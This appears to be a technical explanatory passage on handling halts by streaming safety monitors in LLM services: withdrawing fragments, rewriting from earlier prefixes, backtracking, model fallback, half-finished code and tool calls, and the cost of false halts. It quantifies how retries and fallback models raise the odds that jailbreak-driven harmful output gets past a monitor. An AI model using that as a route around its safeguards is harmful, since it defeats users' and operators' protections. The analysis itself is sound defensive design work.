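After a halt, Anthropic requires the developer to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the whole history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. One likely reason is that a classifier that reads the whole conversation flags the same suspicious material each time. Removing one turn loses little context, but Anthropic's sample code clears everything, so a single mistaken refusal would erase, for example, an hour's conversation about a network fault.

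### Leaving the fragment or withdrawing it

The simplest response to a halt is to leave the released text on the screen and add a notice. If a buffer held each sentence until the monitor had checked it, the released text should contain nothing that the monitor flagged as harmful. It may still be misleading, as the antibiotics example shows, or useless, like the first half of a proof.

The service can also remove text it has already displayed, as Microsoft advises developers who use the asynchronous mode to do when a late warning arrives. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes enforcement, which prevents a violation, from adaptation, which may let the violation happen and then tries to limit the damage. Removing text from a screen is adaptation, and it doesn't remove copies that other programs have already stored or passed on.

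How much withdrawing text helps depends on the kind of harm. Withdrawing a door code does nothing once a visitor has read it. With a false claim it helps, because a reader who sees the claim disappear at least knows that something was wrong with it. But if the halt was a mistake, withdrawing everything also removes harmless text that the user might have wanted to keep.

### Rewriting from an earlier point

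The service could also discard the harmful part and have the model continue from an earlier, harmless prefix instead of ending the answer. Since the model samples its tokens, it may write something different the second time, and a harmless continuation is more likely the further back it starts. Suppose that 40% of completions recommend ammonia if the model starts again after "Open a window before you start", and 90% if it starts after the sentence about bleach. Five attempts would all be harmful 1% of the time from the earlier point and 59% of the time from the later one.

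With a buffer of one sentence, the user has already seen the sentence about bleach by the time the monitor rejects the one about ammonia. Going back further would be the better choice, but it would mean withdrawing text the user has seen. A longer buffer would leave more room to rewrite and make the user wait longer.

Repeated attempts also give the monitor more chances to miss. Let *r* be the share of completions that are harmful and *m* the share of harmful ones that the monitor misses, and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. If the service halts at the first alarm, a harmful answer gets through with probability *rm*. If it keeps trying until a completion passes, the probability is

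$$\frac{rm}{rm+(1-r)}$$

With *r* at 90% and *m* at 10%, halting lets a harmful answer through 9% of the time. A single retry raises that to about 16%, and retrying until something passes raises it to 47%, because out of every 100 attempts, 9 are harmful ones that pass and only 10 are harmless. With *r* at 40%, unlimited retries only raise it from 4% to about 6%. Retrying is therefore reasonable when the model probably produced harmful text by chance, and risky when a jailbreak has made nearly every completion harmful. In both cases, it makes sense to limit the number of attempts.

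Developers can also train a model to backtrack, for example by producing a special token that marks the text so far as discarded. The generation loop still only appends tokens, so the rejected text can stay in the model's context while the surrounding software hides it from the user. This too works cleanly only if the text is still in a buffer. Backtracking doesn't require a separate monitor, but it relies on the model to recognise that it has just written something harmful, and an attack that caused the mistake might also prevent the correction.

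### Passing the request to another model

Anthropic's current documentation instead recommends retrying the refused request on another Claude model. Sending it to the same model again usually produces another refusal. Developers can have Anthropic's servers retry automatically, use Anthropic's software on their own side, or write the retry by hand. Those who write it by hand can redeem a credit to avoid paying to cache the prompt again. Neither the automatic server retry nor the credit is available for Claude Haiku 5.5.

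Anthropic gives no figures for how often the second model succeeds. The experiment by Mishra and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that changing models can avoid a harmful answer, since prompts that drew a harmful answer from one model seldom drew one from all seven. Many of the safe answers were presumably refusals, though, so changing models may only produce a more polite refusal.

The fallback may give users the answer they wanted when a harmless request triggered a false alarm, but it also gives attackers a second chance, just as retries do. The second model's answer therefore needs a check at least as strict as the first model's.

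The service also has to decide what to do with the text the first model has already shown. If the second model starts afresh, the user may see part of an answer followed by a new one that repeats or contradicts it. Removing the partial answer avoids this confusion, but then the text changes while the user is reading it. A service that buffers its text will have shown less of it before the halt, and if the alarm comes in the first sentence, the user notices only a longer wait.

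### Half-written code and unfinished actions

A fragment of code can do damage when somebody runs it, whereas a fragment of prose is at worst incomplete or misleading. Suppose a model is writing a command to delete the folder "/home/ana/photos/old", and a halt cuts it off after "photos". The shortened command is still valid, and it deletes all of Ana's photos. A halt between two lines of a script can also do damage, for example if the first line deletes old records and the missing second line would have restored them from a copy. Many fragments are much safer because a missing bracket stops them from running.

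For code, it therefore makes sense to hold back complete units, such as a command or a function, or at least to prevent anyone from running a halted fragment. Frequent checks also put more load on the service when the output is code. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a team whose functions average about 5,000 characters. With a check every 50 characters, each function needs 100 checks, and 15 developers who each generate one function need 1,500. In this example, the service starts rejecting requests and code completions stall halfway. One alternative AWS proposes is a pre-commit hook, which checks finished code when a developer is about to save it to a shared project. The hook catches dangerous code before it enters the project, but it doesn't catch instructions for malware that the user only wanted to read.

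Tool calls raise a similar problem, because a halt between two complete calls can leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a later flight. If it cancels the old booking and the monitor then halts it because of something in its next message, the customer is left without a flight. A half-written call usually does nothing, because most software refuses a request it can't parse.

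A buffer can't fix this by holding both calls until the second is ready, because the agent needs the airline's response to the cancellation before it can continue. The program in Ligatti and colleagues' example needs a reply to its email in the same way. The monitor has to check each call before the call runs, and the developer has to plan for a halt after any of them. If the agent booked the new seat before cancelling the old one, a halt between the two calls would leave the customer with two bookings, which is easier to fix than having none.

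Holding a single tool call is much easier than holding text, because nobody is reading the call as it arrives and the agent has to wait for the result anyway. A check of a few dozen milliseconds therefore makes little difference. Microsoft lists proposed tool calls and tool responses as separate points where its guardrails can intervene, though both were still in preview.

### What a wrong halt costs the user

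When a system wrongly halts an answer, the user loses the rest of the text and the time spent waiting, and may not know what to change. They may also have to pay for the partial answer. Azure charges for the prompt and for the tokens generated before the filter stopped the output, so if the filter stops a 1,000-token answer at token 600, the customer pays for 600 tokens that are probably of no use to them.

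What follows a halt affects how readily a service should halt. The earlier threshold rule weighs *c*, the harm done by a false halt, against *h*, the harm that a halt would still prevent, and gives a threshold of 10% when *h* is nine times *c*. Suppose a fallback model cuts *c* by 80% by giving most wrongly halted users a good answer anyway. The threshold then falls to about 2%. If the service instead clears the whole conversation after each refusal and triples *c*, the threshold rises to 25%.

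The calculation assumes that *h* stays the same. A fallback model that sometimes completes the harmful answer reduces the benefit of halting, which raises the threshold again. A company can measure both effects by running the fallback on a sample of halted requests, without showing the results to users, and counting the useful and harmful answers.
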